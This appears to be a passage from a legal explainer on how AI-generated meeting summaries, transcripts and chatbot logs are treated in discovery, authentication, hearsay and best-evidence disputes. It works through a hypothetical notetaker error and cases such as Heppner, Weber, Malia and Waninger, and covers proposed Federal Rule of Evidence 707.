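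The facts don't fully explain the difference between the rulings. Rakoff examined the chatbot's terms of service and treated Anthropic, the company behind it, as an outsider. Patti didn't examine ChatGPT's terms and thought it didn't matter that the program might have administrators in the background. For work product, Patti's view is more persuasive, since Anthropic was not Heppner's opponent and storing a file with a vendor doesn't normally give the other side access to it. But that view doesn't help with attorney-client privilege, which can be lost through disclosure to any outsider.

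A company can't count on *Warner* or *Morgan*, because it can't appear in federal court without a lawyer. Suppose the manager gets the supplier's letter, pastes it into a personal chatbot account and asks whether the company has to pay. That looks a lot like *Heppner*, and the supplier could ask for the chat. The company would have a much better argument for withholding the chat if its lawyer had told the manager to use the company's own AI tool, under a contract that keeps chats confidential and bars training on them. However, none of these rulings decides that point.

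Lawyers can lose protection for their own prompts too. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order that protected lawyers' prompts until the lawyers gave them to investigators or client witnesses to use. Once those people testified, the prompts had to be disclosed.

The AI summary of the March 3 meeting has neither protection, because the company made it in the ordinary course of business, before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. A later meeting between the manager and the company's lawyers may be privileged. If an AI notetaker emails a summary of that meeting to everyone invited, including an outside consultant, the company may lose the privilege before anyone notices. The easiest precaution is to turn the notetaker off for that meeting.

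### When the minutes, the summary and the transcript disagree

Suppose an assistant also typed minutes of the March 3 meeting, and the transcript survived but the recording did not. The company would then have three accounts of the same sentence.

| Version | What it has on the payment | Who will quote it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | "Supplier payment discussed. Legal to advise." | The company |
| AI summary | "Payment of $240,000 to the supplier: approved." | The supplier |
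| AI transcript | "We can pay them $240,000 if the legal team clears the indemnity clause." | Both |

The transcript keeps the condition but changes "could" to "can", which makes the offer sound firmer. The company will cite the "if", the supplier will cite the "can", and neither can play the recording to settle the dispute.

The company has to produce all three, because discovery covers relevant documents even when they are wrong. A policy that makes the minutes the official record establishes which version employees should follow, but it doesn't let the company withhold the others. Deleting the summary because it is wrong would be a serious mistake once the duty to preserve has begun. The company should also produce the June correction.

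Logs and prompts can explain why the versions differ. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) notes that AI chats may show that someone deliberately removed unfavorable information from a summary. If the log contains the instruction "make this shorter and drop the legal caveats", the supplier has evidence that a person caused the omission. If it contains only the standard template, the company can show that the software dropped the condition without being told to, which is a much better explanation to give a jury.

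If the company states in a sworn answer that its transcript is complete and accurate, without having compared it with the recording, it may have to retract the statement when an attendee's own recording turns up. It is safer to describe how the software made each version and who, if anyone, reviewed it.

The supplier has the same duties. If its own notetaker was on the call, its summary may include the condition. The company should ask for that summary early, before the supplier's system automatically deletes the recording it was based on.

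### Agreeing on AI rules in advance

Lawyers also use language models to decide which of a client's documents to hand over, and the two sides can negotiate how the models are used. If a judge enters their agreement as an order, it binds both sides. The Sedona Conference, a group of legal experts whose guidance on electronic evidence is well regarded but doesn't bind judges, has published a *Generative AI in Discovery Primer*. Esquire Solutions recommends it as a source on common pretrial problems with AI. eDiscovery Today (2025) reported that Sedona had also announced a separate group to study whether prompts, inputs, outputs and training data can be obtained in discovery and admitted as evidence.

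On July 6, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California entered such an agreement in a copyright case by authors against the AI chip company Cerebras. Twigger believes it is the first to treat generative AI review as a category with its own rules. A side that uses AI to select documents has to:

- disclose each model's identity and version and where it runs;
- hand over all its prompts, and any change to them within three business days;
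- have people confirm every decision to withhold a document as privileged;
- check for hallucination, oversummarization and misclassification;
- test a random sample of the documents that the AI excluded;
- keep logs of how the prompts changed.

The federal rules did not require this much. Twigger says she would not have agreed to it, because the prompts might count as protected work product. She guesses that lawyers who had been through the OpenAI case preferred a demanding agreement to fighting over each question separately. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a court in the same district declined to give AI document review any extra scrutiny, according to Paul, Weiss' *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). A party that signs an agreement like the one with Cerebras may therefore give up more than a judge would have required.

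The agreement calls for a sample with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents, compared with about 385 for the 5-point margin common in older kinds of software-assisted review. If the elusion rate, which is the share of excluded documents that are relevant, is above 3%, the two sides must meet and take corrective steps.

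A 3% limit on the elusion rate can still let the AI miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose the AI excludes 100,000 documents, 3% of which are relevant, so it misses 3,000. If it correctly selected 10,000 others, it found 77% of the relevant documents, which is within the 70% to 80% range that Twigger says courts have generally accepted. If it correctly selected only 2,000, it found 40%, but the elusion rate is the same. The Cerebras agreement also requires each side to report the share of relevant documents found, but only the elusion rate triggers corrective steps. A company negotiating a similar agreement should ask for a minimum share of relevant documents found as well as a maximum elusion rate.

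## Authenticating an AI-generated record in court

If the supplier's case goes to trial, the supplier's lawyers will want the jury to read the line in the summary that lists the $240,000 payment as approved. They first have to authenticate the summary, which means giving the court enough evidence to conclude that it is what they say it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold for authentication. How easily the lawyers can meet it depends on what they say the summary is.

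### What the supplier claims the summary is

A judge can admit a document without believing it is genuine, as long as the evidence is strong enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is. The jury then decides for itself. Baker Botts, a law firm, contrasts this with the higher preponderance standard, under which the party offering an item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not.

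The table shows four claims that someone might make about the supplier's summary.

| Claim | What would support it | Effect of losing the recording |
|---|---|---|
| The notetaker wrote it on March 3 | The email that delivered it, the system log, or an employee who received it | None |
| Nobody has changed it since | A matching hash or the audit trail | None |
| The analyst used it for the budget | The analyst's testimony or the access log | None |
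| It is an accurate account of the meeting | A comparison with the recording, or testimony from people who attended | Only the testimony is left |

A careful lawyer for the supplier would make only the first claim, which needs almost no proof, especially since the company itself handed over the summary from its own contract file. Jurors who see the word "approved" may then assume the fourth claim even though no one has proved it. Whether they may use the summary as proof of the approval depends mainly on the hearsay rule, which is separate from authentication.

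A New Jersey lawsuit could depend on the same distinction. FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* (2026) describes the suit Lindsay Waninger filed against her former employer, Marathon Engineering, on August 12, 2026. The company had fired her on a video call while the AI notetaker Fireflies was running, and the tool allegedly kept running after she left. It then sent her a link to a transcript in which a supervisor hopes her replacement will be "a relatively strapping young man".

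Waninger can testify that Fireflies sent her this text, but not that anyone said it, because she was no longer on the call. To prove that someone did, she would need the supervisors' testimony, the audio, or evidence that the tool reports speech accurately. The law firm FordHarrison calls the document a transcript in some places and a "non-verbatim" summary in others. The difference could matter a lot, because the word "strapping" in a summary may have come from the model rather than a speaker. When the firm wrote about the document, no court had decided whether to admit it.

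### Six ways to authenticate the summary

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. Rule 902 lets a party authenticate some items with a written certificate instead of a live witness, if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the material. The table applies the most relevant provisions to the supplier's summary.

| Route | To prove that the notetaker wrote it | To prove that it is accurate, without the recording |
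|---|---|---|
| Witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1) | An employee who received the summary recognizes it | Someone who attended has to remember what the manager said |
| Distinctive characteristics, 901(b)(4) | The layout, meeting title and names match the notetaker's other summaries | Fails, because a wrong summary would have the same features |
| Accurate process or system, 901(b)(9) | An administrator shows that the system correctly saves and dates what the notetaker writes | Tests on other meetings can give an error rate, but nobody can check this summary |
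| Certificate for routine business records, 902(11) | The records custodian certifies that the company routinely makes and keeps such summaries | The custodian can vouch for the routine but not for the manager's words |
| Certificate for an electronic process, 902(13) | A qualified person certifies how the system produced the file | Has the same limits as 901(b)(9) |
| Certificate for copied data, 902(14) | A technician certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's | Fails, because a hash only compares files |

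While the recording exists, an attendee can confirm that it captures the meeting, and the jury can compare it with the summary. Once the recording is gone, proving the summary accurate depends on memory, which the summary may have distorted. The threshold for authentication is still low. If someone from the supplier was on the call and testifies that the manager approved the payment, that would probably be enough to authenticate the summary, even as an accurate account. The manager would testify that the approval was conditional, and the jury would have to decide which of them to believe.

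A witness doesn't need to understand a technology to authenticate its output. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, discusses a case in which a woman used an Apple AirTag tracker to follow missing mail. The Eighth Circuit allowed the tracking evidence although she was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device". That is reasonable for a device that people can test by walking to the place on the map, but an employee who has used an AI notetaker for a year may never have compared one of its summaries with a recording.

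Certificates are cheaper than witnesses, but a court may reject a vague one. In *United States v. Gogic*, a 2025 case in New York, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that it had allegedly decrypted and organized using AI. The judge refused to admit them in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In a Mississippi case about a UPS truck, certificates for the truck's movement data failed because they didn't address whether the system was accurate.

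A certificate that the summary is "a true copy from our files" would also fall short if the supplier needed to prove that the summary was accurate. Provenance data would help the signer identify the model, the template and the first output, but it wouldn't let them certify what the manager said.

Courts may also treat a summary more strictly than the recording behind it. In *Loma Deli Grocery*, a federal court in New York suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the data that went into it. By that reasoning, the recording is data and the summary is output, so a company that keeps the summary and deletes the recording has deleted the one that would have been easier to authenticate.

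Some government documents need even less proof, because Rule 902 accepts an official seal or certification. Thomson Reuters warns that courts could therefore admit fabrications that have passed through official channels, such as AI-generated documents that become official records after someone files them with an agency. A false AI summary in an agency's contract file could reach court the same way.

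### Whether to repeal the rule on accurate processes

Rule 901(b)(9) seems the natural rule for authenticating AI-generated records, because it covers evidence describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Parties rarely rely on the rule, at least in cases that lead to written opinions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports a search of two legal databases for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026, which found 19 that dealt with authentication under the rule.

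The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 opinions. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two, and succeeded in both. In the other 17, the court or the opposing party raised the rule, and the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible in ten. Thirteen opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence.

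Nineteen opinions are a small and unusual sample. Judges don't have to write about a printout nobody disputes, so the rule may be used more often than the count suggests. Only *Gogic* involved AI-made evidence, so the study can't show how judges would treat a meeting summary. In U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), a witness reports looking for cases in which someone had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and finding none as of January 2026.

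Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal the rule. The other examples in Rule 901(b) each authenticate one particular item, such as a letter or a voice on a recording, but this one validates a machine that can produce any number of items, each of which still needs authenticating. Whether a machine works properly is a question of reliability, and Imwinkelried argues that the low threshold for authentication is the wrong test for that. Under that threshold, a party would need only enough evidence for a jury to find that an AI system is accurate, even if the judge was not convinced.

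The wording can also make authentication too hard. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a party offering a Google Earth image would have to establish the service's "reliability and accuracy", which is much more than showing that the image came from Google Earth. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the federal committee on evidence rules, noted that the *Gogic* court had arguably made the same mistake, treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

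Capra agreed that the rule is "problematic" but advised the committee not to take up repeal. Abolishing a rule is a major step, and this one helps authenticate the output of simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would also remove AI evidence from the existing rule's scope. In November 2025 the committee accepted this advice. It called the rule "an odd fit" but didn't want to remove it without studying what else depends on it.

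Nearly all of the 19 opinions involved phones, computers, GPS devices and similar electronics, and none concerned a scale or a blood pressure monitor. The essay still recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, because the revised draft of Rule 707 covers only AI. Without 901(b)(9), a witness with no technical knowledge might introduce ordinary computer data, and nobody would have to show that the system was accurate. Imwinkelried has the better argument about where the test belongs, but repealing the rule before writing a replacement would remove a useful check.

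### The Sedona decision tree

Judges have had to fit AI evidence into rules that predate it. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes between evidence that both sides agree came from AI and evidence that one side presents as real and the other calls a deepfake (an AI fabrication). The supplier's summary belongs in the first group because both sides agree that the notetaker wrote it. They disagree about whether it describes the meeting accurately.

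In April 2026 the Sedona Conference published a nine-page decision tree for AI-generated evidence by the retired federal judge Paul Grimm, Maura Grossman and the lawyer Kevin Brady. eDiscovery Today's *Decision Tree for Evaluating AI-Generated Evidence* outlines the tree's five parts. The list below applies each part, in order, to the supplier's summary.

1. Separate the judge's questions from the jury's. The judge would rule on hearsay, while the jury would have the last word on whether the summary is genuine.
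2. Ask whether the evidence is relevant, using four questions. The summary is plainly relevant, because the lawsuit is about whether the company approved the payment.
3. Authenticate it, using six requirements or considerations. The supplier would have to state what it claims the summary is and choose a route under Rule 901 or 902.
4. Apply the standard of proof. A reasonable jury could easily find that the notetaker wrote the summary. Proving that its contents are reliable would take much more.
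5. Follow nine practice pointers for the party offering the evidence. The supplier should ask for the notetaker's logs and settings during discovery, long before trial.

The tree starts with the division between judge and jury because it affects how much the party offering an AI system's output must prove before the jury sees it. If the judge treats the system's accuracy as part of authentication, a light check may be enough. The party must prove accuracy first if the judge treats it as a question of reliability.

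Kilpatrick's *Authenticity on Trial* suggests that when a model does the analysis itself, the parties may need to examine its training data, validation studies, known error rates and any tests outside the vendor's control to authenticate its output. Few companies could produce these for an AI notetaker. A company that had closely checked a random sample of its own summaries would at least have an error rate to offer, though the supplier could use a high rate against the company.

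*AI-generated evidence*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, includes bench cards for state judges. The cards list questions to ask about the source of AI evidence, its chain of custody, its metadata and how it was verified. The guide also recommends considering a neutral expert when the technology is complex, but an expert may cost more than a small contract dispute is worth.

Suppose an attendee finds an old download of the recording in which the manager says "if the legal team clears it". The supplier might still allege that the download is a deepfake and that someone cloned the manager's voice to add the condition. If the company had kept a hash of the original recording, it could answer the allegation by showing that the download's hash matches. Without that hash, the company could call the manager or another attendee to confirm that the recording is real, which would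 normally be enough under Rule 901.

The federal committee has drafted a stricter test for such disputes, Rule 901(c), but has not adopted it. Baker Botts explains that the party alleging a deepfake would first have to make a threshold showing of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the item is authentic. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil litigation rules, refers to a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the draft is necessary.

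### One question to Copilot, three answers

A New York judge ran a small test of AI evidence in *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024). Susan Weber managed her nephew's trust, which owned a house in the Bahamas. The nephew complained that she should have sold the house years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 from a sale in 2004 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund, and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations.

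Ranson couldn't remember what he had typed into Copilot. He didn't know what sources it had used and couldn't explain how it reached an answer. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, therefore asked Copilot the same question on three court computers: what was the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from December 31, 2004, through January 31, 2021?

| Court computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
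| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

The answers differ by only about 0.3%. Schopf acknowledged that the variations were not large, but he thought any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. That is a fair concern about arithmetic, since the same calculation should give the same answer every time. But the test measured only consistency, and calculating the result from the fund's published returns would have been a better check.

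Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable enough for court. It replied that experts should verify its answers, and he took this as a sign that its developers recognized the need for human supervision. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, whether favorable or not, because the model generates it in the same way as any other answer.

The outcome didn't depend on Copilot, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages figures for other reasons and the nephew had failed to prove that his aunt did anything wrong. Ranson calculated damages from 2004, although the trust didn't own the house until 2008, and in his supplemental report he ignored the $485,000 from its actual sale in 2022.

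The ruling still set out a rule for AI evidence. Lawyers must disclose that AI generated an item before offering it as evidence, and the item should go through a *Frye* hearing, in which the court asks whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Schopf contrasted Copilot with DNA software that New York's highest court had accepted after a full hearing, which included peer-reviewed articles and expert testimony on the mathematics. Ranson had insisted that people in his field generally accept AI tools for drafting expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication that supported this.

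Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, argues that AI needed no special rule. An expert who uses a spreadsheet already has to let the other side see the assumptions and check the numbers, and one who uses a chatbot should have to do the same. This is right for experts, who are in court to explain a method. But a meeting summary usually has no one who can explain how it was produced. The manager can explain what happened in the meeting and an administrator can explain the settings, but neither can explain why the model wrote "approved".

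*Weber* is a trial-level decision from one New York county, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. FordHarrison, which advises employers, nevertheless recommends a *Frye* hearing for any AI-generated evidence, including transcripts from AI notetakers. A hearing seems excessive when a party only wants to show what the software wrote, but it makes more sense when the party wants the jury to accept the AI's account as accurate.

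### England's presumption that computers work

English courts start from the opposite position and presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) simplifies this to "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was working.

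The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party offering a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. It also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the section repealed and "got its way".

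The Post Office was then prosecuting the people who ran its branches, known as subpostmasters, when their accounts showed money missing. The figures came from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. In May 2024, Parliament quashed the convictions from 1999 onwards.

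The presumption can't account for the whole increase, because Horizon was also new. In a statement quoted by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, the ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept subpostmasters from challenging the system effectively. But the presumption made those failures more damaging, because subpostmasters had to raise a doubt about Horizon while the organization prosecuting them held the evidence for it.

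Reform has been slow. The ministry collected evidence from January to April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew the amendment. A month later she proposed requiring the court to be reasonably satisfied that disputed computer evidence is reliable, and withdrew that amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister seemed determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation.

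Parallel Parliament reports that Arbuthnot also described a letter from the minister comparing other countries. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice there had not "ground to a halt".

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, is more worried about the burden of proving that computers worked. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring that proof in every case involving computer output. The committee approved draft amendments on hearsay and computer evidence, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had pressed for change. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on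 June 29, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The rules and proposed amendments concern criminal cases, so they would not directly help a company in a contract dispute.

The ministry's proposed reform covers evidence generated by software, including AI, so it would apply to an AI summary. It would not apply to the recording that was summarized, because the ministry wants to exclude material that a device merely captures. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a UK research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the highest for complex probabilistic systems and the lowest for regulated, rule-based devices. A language model would presumably need the highest level.

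Both the presumption and the old section 69 poorly suit the supplier's summary, because they focus on whether the computer was working properly. Horizon had faults that an engineer could in principle find and fix, but the notetaker that dropped the manager's condition may have had none. Its servers were running, its log shows no errors, and it produced a fluent summary within minutes, as its makers intended. An expert could truthfully testify that it was operating normally on March 3, even though the summary was wrong about the payment.

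## Whether a court may accept a summary as true

Even after the supplier authenticates the summary, the hearsay rule may stop the jury from treating "Payment of $240,000 to the supplier: approved" as proof that the company approved the payment.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that it is true. US federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But if the supplier offers the line only to explain why the analyst put $240,000 in the budget, the line isn't hearsay, and the company can ask the judge to tell jurors to use it only for that purpose.

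### Two layers in one line

The line in the contract file has two layers, the manager's statement at the meeting and the notetaker's written account of it. Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if each layer falls under an exception to the hearsay rule or an exclusion from it.

The supplier should have little trouble introducing the manager's words. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, and this includes an employee's statements about matters within their job. The company can't use that provision to introduce its own manager's remark. But words that have legal effect simply because someone says them, such as an offer or an acceptance, are not hearsay either. If the supplier was on the call, the manager's sentence was arguably a conditional offer, and on that basis either side could prove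 the manager said it. If the meeting was internal, the company could try Rule 803(3), the hearsay exception for statements of a person's intention at the time.

The notetaker's account is much harder to classify, because the hearsay rule was written for people.

### Why machine output usually escapes the rule

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a printout from a machine is usually outside the hearsay rule, and the party offering it doesn't need an exception.

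A federal court in Tennessee applied this reasoning to an AI product in *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, decided on July 3, 2025. A policyholder had sued over a denied insurance claim, and State Farm relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models with AI, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. According to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court disagreed because the report contained raw data from a machine or algorithm. The court cited *Lyngaas v. Curaden*, a 2021 federal appeals court ruling that logs summarizing fax transmissions were not hearsay. That ruling had cited a case about a report from a taser.

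A fax log lists what the machine itself did, and a taser's report is similar. The label "raw data" fits the wind report less well, because that report reconstructed a storm from models and partial observations. A meeting summary is even less like a fax log, because it reports what people said.

Internet Cases argues that if AI output only restates or reorganizes what a person told it, a court is likely to treat it as containing that person's assertion and apply the hearsay rule. Otherwise, anyone could make inadmissible hearsay admissible by pasting it into a chatbot. This argument covers what the manager said, but it doesn't fully answer how to treat an error the AI introduced. The manager never asserted that anyone had approved the payment, so the word "approved" doesn't reflect any human assertion.

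An AI summarizer is more like an interpreter than a fax machine. Federal courts often treat an interpreter as a conduit, so that the translated words still count as the speaker's own. They consider who supplied the interpreter, how skilled the interpreter was, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, and whether people later acted consistently with the translation. A transcript could fit this approach reasonably well, but a summary fits it badly because it leaves out most of what the speaker said.

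The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives a different reason for thinking that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee has good reason to doubt that the remedy will work, but that doubt is a strange reason to admit the output. Courts don't admit everything a dead witness wrote, even though the witness can't be cross-examined.

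The result is odd in the supplier's case. If a human assistant had typed "approved" in the minutes, the minutes would be hearsay, and the judge would have to find an exception or exclusion to admit them. When software writes the same word, the hearsay objection may no longer apply, even though it is no easier to question anyone about the entry.

### The supplier offers the company's own file

Rule 801(d)(2) also covers a statement that a party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true". If the company adopted the summary, the supplier can use it against the company even if AI output counts as hearsay.

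Storing a summary is weak evidence that the company adopted it, especially if software saved the file and nobody read it. Acting on a summary is much stronger evidence, and the company's analyst used this one for the budget.

The budget paper may be better evidence for the supplier than the summary. The analyst wrote "Committed spending: $240,000" as part of their job, so the paper is the company's statement under the ordinary rule, and there is no need to argue about whether software output counts as one. The paper is admissible even though the analyst knew nothing about the meeting, because an opposing party's statement doesn't require first-hand knowledge or proof of reliability. The rule is based on the assumption that a party can explain its own words. Here, the company would have to call the analyst to testify that the figure came from an AI summary nobody had checked.

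If the company offered its own June correction to prove there was no approval, the supplier could object that it was hearsay. But when one party introduces a statement, Rule 106 lets the other demand that the jury also see any statement that "in fairness" belongs beside it. Since a 2023 amendment, it can do so despite a hearsay objection. So the company has a good argument that jurors should read the June correction together with the March entry.

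### The Fireflies account in *Waninger*

*Waninger v. Marathon Engineering*, the New Jersey lawsuit over an AI account of a dismissal meeting, has the same two layers. Lindsay Waninger, who had worked for the company for less than three months, alleges sex discrimination. The supervisor's alleged hope for "a relatively strapping young man" shouldn't cause much difficulty as hearsay. Waninger would offer the remark to show bias, not to prove that anything in it is true, and the supervisor was an employee talking about hiring.

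Waninger's difficulty is with the second layer, because she needs the account to prove that the supervisor used those words. Marathon allegedly set up the Fireflies tool, but the tool sent out the link. That is much weaker evidence of adoption than the supplier has, since nothing in the allegations FordHarrison describes suggests that anyone at Marathon relied on the account. If a court follows the reasoning in *Malia*, Waninger may not need to show adoption, because the account would not be hearsay, but she would still have to authenticate it.

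FordHarrison notes that the company will probably have to disclose the account in discovery even if no jury sees it, and that it could identify witnesses or lead to further investigation. Waninger's lawyers can use it to question each supervisor under oath about the remark, and if one of them admits making it, the AI account will hardly matter.

### The company offers a summary in its favor

Now suppose the notetaker had kept the condition. The summary in the contract file reads "Payment of $240,000 possible if the legal team clears the indemnity clause", the recording no longer exists, and the company wants the jury to accept the line as true. The company can't rely on Rule 801(d)(2), which covers a party's statements only when the party's opponent offers them. It could argue that the summary is machine output and so not hearsay. If the judge disagrees, the company's best option is Rule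 803(6), the business records exception, which admits routine records even if they are hearsay. The table compares an unreviewed summary with each requirement of that exception.

| Requirement | Does the summary meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone made the record at or near the time | Yes on timing, because the notetaker produced it two minutes after the meeting |
| The record came from someone with knowledge, or from information that such a person transmitted | Doubtful |
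| The organization kept it in the course of a regular activity | Yes, in the contract file |
| Making such records was a regular practice | Yes if the notetaker runs at every contract meeting, doubtful if the manager switched it on once |
| A custodian or other qualified witness shows all this, in person or by certificate | Easy for the routine, hard for the knowledge |
| The opponent does not show that the source, method or circumstances make the record untrustworthy | Depends on the evidence about the tool and any review |

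Software has no first-hand knowledge of the payment, so the company would argue that the manager had that knowledge and transmitted it by speaking into the microphone, with the notetaker acting as a typist. That argument works if the notetaker passed on what the manager said, but the parties dispute whether it did. If the model added the "if" because payments usually have conditions, nobody with knowledge transmitted that condition.

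Courts also generally expect everyone who supplies information for a business record to be acting in the course of that business. The company's manager was, but the supplier's sales director had no duty to help the company keep good records. If the summary adds that the sales director "accepted the condition", the company needs a separate ground for admitting that remark. It has one, because the sales director works for the opposing party. A remark by an outside consultant would be harder to admit.

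The timing and practice requirements also rule out offering a new summary generated for the lawsuit. If the company fed a surviving transcript into a better model after the supplier's letter arrived in month nine, that summary would be nine months late and would not be part of the company's routine. Filing whichever of several versions reads best would raise similar doubts about regular practice, even if the company did it on the day of the meeting.

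Most of the dispute would be about trustworthiness. Rule 803(6) puts the burden on the opponent, so the supplier has to show that the summary is untrustworthy. Without the recording, the supplier can't point to a specific error, but it can still show that nobody checked the summary, that the tool has reported conditional statements as decisions in other meetings, or that the company deleted the only means of checking. The company could answer with the error rate from a careful sample of its own summaries. If 2% of them had material errors, the judge might find that rate acceptable for routine records but still hesitate over a line worth $240,000.

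### What a human reviewer changes

Suppose instead that someone who attended the meeting checked the payment line against the recording two days later, corrected it and signed it. The entry is then a statement by a person with knowledge, made near the time of the meeting. It fits the business records exception well if such reviews are routine. The company also has a witness whom the supplier can cross-examine.

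Under current law, a summary that nobody checked may therefore face no hearsay objection, because no person made a statement, while one that an employee checked clearly falls under the hearsay rule and needs an exception. A company still has good reason to review its summaries. A judge can exclude unreviewed output under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and a jury is likely to trust a signed check more than an explanation of how the software works.

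A reviewed summary can also help when a witness has forgotten the meeting. Rule 803(5), on recorded recollections, lets a party read a record to the jury if the witness once knew the facts, can no longer remember them well enough to testify fully, and made or adopted the record while the facts were fresh in their memory. A manager who replied "Yes, that's right" to the summary on the afternoon of March 3 may have adopted it. The manager must also be able to testify that the record accurately reflects what they knew then, and a manager who routinely approves summaries without reading them could not honestly say so.

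### Proving what a missing recording contained

The opposing party may also object that the jury should hear the recording itself. Rule 1002, known as the best evidence rule, requires the original when a party wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph. Even when a recording exists, the manager can testify from memory about what was said, because that testimony describes the meeting rather than the recording.

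A summary is different because the audio was the notetaker's only source. A judge could therefore treat the summary as evidence of what the recording contained. While the recording exists, either the supplier or the company can insist on playing it. That is right, because 25 seconds of audio would settle most of the argument.

Once the recording is gone, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its content, unless the party offering it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. The supplier meets this condition because it had no part in the deletion. The company probably meets it too if its system deleted the recording on day 60, before anyone could foresee a dispute. If the company deliberately let the deletion happen after a legal threat, it could lose the right to prove the content through its own summary and also face sanctions for the loss.

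Rule 1004 doesn't rank the substitutes. A full transcript, a one-page AI summary and an attendee's recollection are all acceptable as other evidence of the content, and under Rule 1008 the jury decides which of them is accurate. This approach is sensible for a carbon copy and a witness's memory, but less so when one of the substitutes is a fluent AI summary that looks more precise than the transcript it came from. Satisfying Rule 1004 also doesn't resolve the hearsay objection, so the judge has to rule on both.

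Rule 1006 allows a summary to prove the content of recordings or documents too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, provided that the underlying material is admissible and the other side can examine or copy it. A single 50-minute meeting is hardly voluminous. If the dispute covered 200 such meetings, or about 167 hours of audio, an AI summary might be a practical way to present them, as long as the supplier got the recordings and could test the summary against them. The rule doesn't help if the source has been lost, although that is when the company would most need to rely on the summary.

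### How Rule 707 began

A summary can pass all these tests without anyone showing that the notetaker is reliable. The federal rules already require proof of reliability for expert testimony. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. If an expert relies on AI, the judge can examine the AI as part of the expert's method. But if an employee prints out the AI's answer, Rule 702 may not apply.

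Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence committee voted 8 to 1 on May 2, 2025, to publish a draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the Justice Department cast the only opposing vote, both then and on June 10, when the Standing Committee, which supervises the evidence committee, approved publication.

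The draft published that August would have required "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements, if the same evidence would fall under that rule when a witness gave it. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The comment period ran until February 16, 2026, and the committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers at a January hearing were also skeptical.

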